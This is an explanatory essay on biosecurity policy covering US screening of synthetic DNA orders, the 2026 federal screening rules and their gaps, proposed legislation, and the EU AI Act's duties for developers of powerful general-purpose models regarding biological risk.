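DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and describes the steps that companies and the government took afterward as reactive. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both orders and customers.

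Voluntary screening of DNA orders puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a DNA company, points out that a supplier that skips screening may win the business. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

On 3 June 2026, a broad group of scientists, AI developers and former officials, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for suppliers to screen orders. Their letter, printed in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls the evidence about present threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that screening missed.

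The signatories' argument is strong because it does not depend on a particular forecast. The letter was also easy for AI companies to sign because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden of screening falls mainly on the companies that make DNA. Some DNA suppliers signed too, which suggests that they find the burden tolerable if their competitors have to share it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after a deadline set by presidential order. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also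 use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

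### Lists, functions and missing customers

Whether this policy will catch a new threat depends largely on how NIST defines a sequence of concern. The 2024 framework that the policy replaced counted a sequence if its closest match belonged to an agent on the Select Agent list or, for foreign orders, the export control list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

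Designs unlike anything in nature should be screened by function, but this is much harder than matching names or sequences. A supplier has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do, and scientists lack good data for many of the traits that matter. Software strict enough to catch dangerous orders would therefore also stop many harmless ones. The new policy requires NIST to maintain both a list and an algorithm, and to test how well screening software works. How well the policy covers unfamiliar threats will depend on how well the algorithm detects dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

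Several biosecurity specialists welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but called it too narrow, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays interviews from *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agrees that it will make misuse harder, but objects that some key terms are vague and that the rules cover only federally funded researchers. Gronvall adds that the rules apply only in the United States and do not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories.

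If 90% of orders went to suppliers that screen, a customer who gave no thought to screening would face a check 90% of the time, but an attacker trying to avoid a check would look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% could therefore do little to stop a careful attacker, while still catching careless ones and accidental orders.

Others worry about the burden. Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. Endy told *Science* that NIST has many tasks to complete in a short time and no assurance of enough money. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

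Congress could extend the rules to private customers. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine this bill with one in the House, and to direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. A law would also be harder to reverse than the current policy, which a later president could revise.

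A national law would not cover foreign suppliers, and China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers by ChinaTalk's count. The American and Chinese governments could address this by including screening in their talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell to American customers. Suppliers with no American business would not have that incentive. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Large suppliers support compulsory screening partly for good reasons, but they could also gain from standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

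### European duties for AI developers

The American screening policy does not place its main duties on developers of AI models or biological design software. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A developer must assess whether its model makes an attack or accident substantially easier or more damaging. It must define levels of risk in advance and say which level it considers acceptable and what safeguards it will use. It must also test the model and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release. This process resembles the companies'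 own if-then commitments, but a regulator can question the developer's answers and, under the AI Act's timetable, has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Because the code concerns what a model can help people do, it can cover a biological agent that isn't on any list. Its main gap is that it may not cover specialised biological models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A specialised biological model often uses less computing power and may not count as general-purpose, even if it is better at designing a virus. The rules do cover the largest open-weight models.

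Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. One could also object that the code is too lenient, because developers still propose their own risk levels and a company could set one that is easy to meet. The AI Office can challenge that choice, but it has as little evidence about new biological threats as the company does.

Anthropic has asked governments to impose similar duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company proposed a framework in June 2026 that would require developers to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A separate part of the proposal covers society's ability to withstand biological and cyber threats, which would matter most when an attacker uses a model that no such agency oversees.
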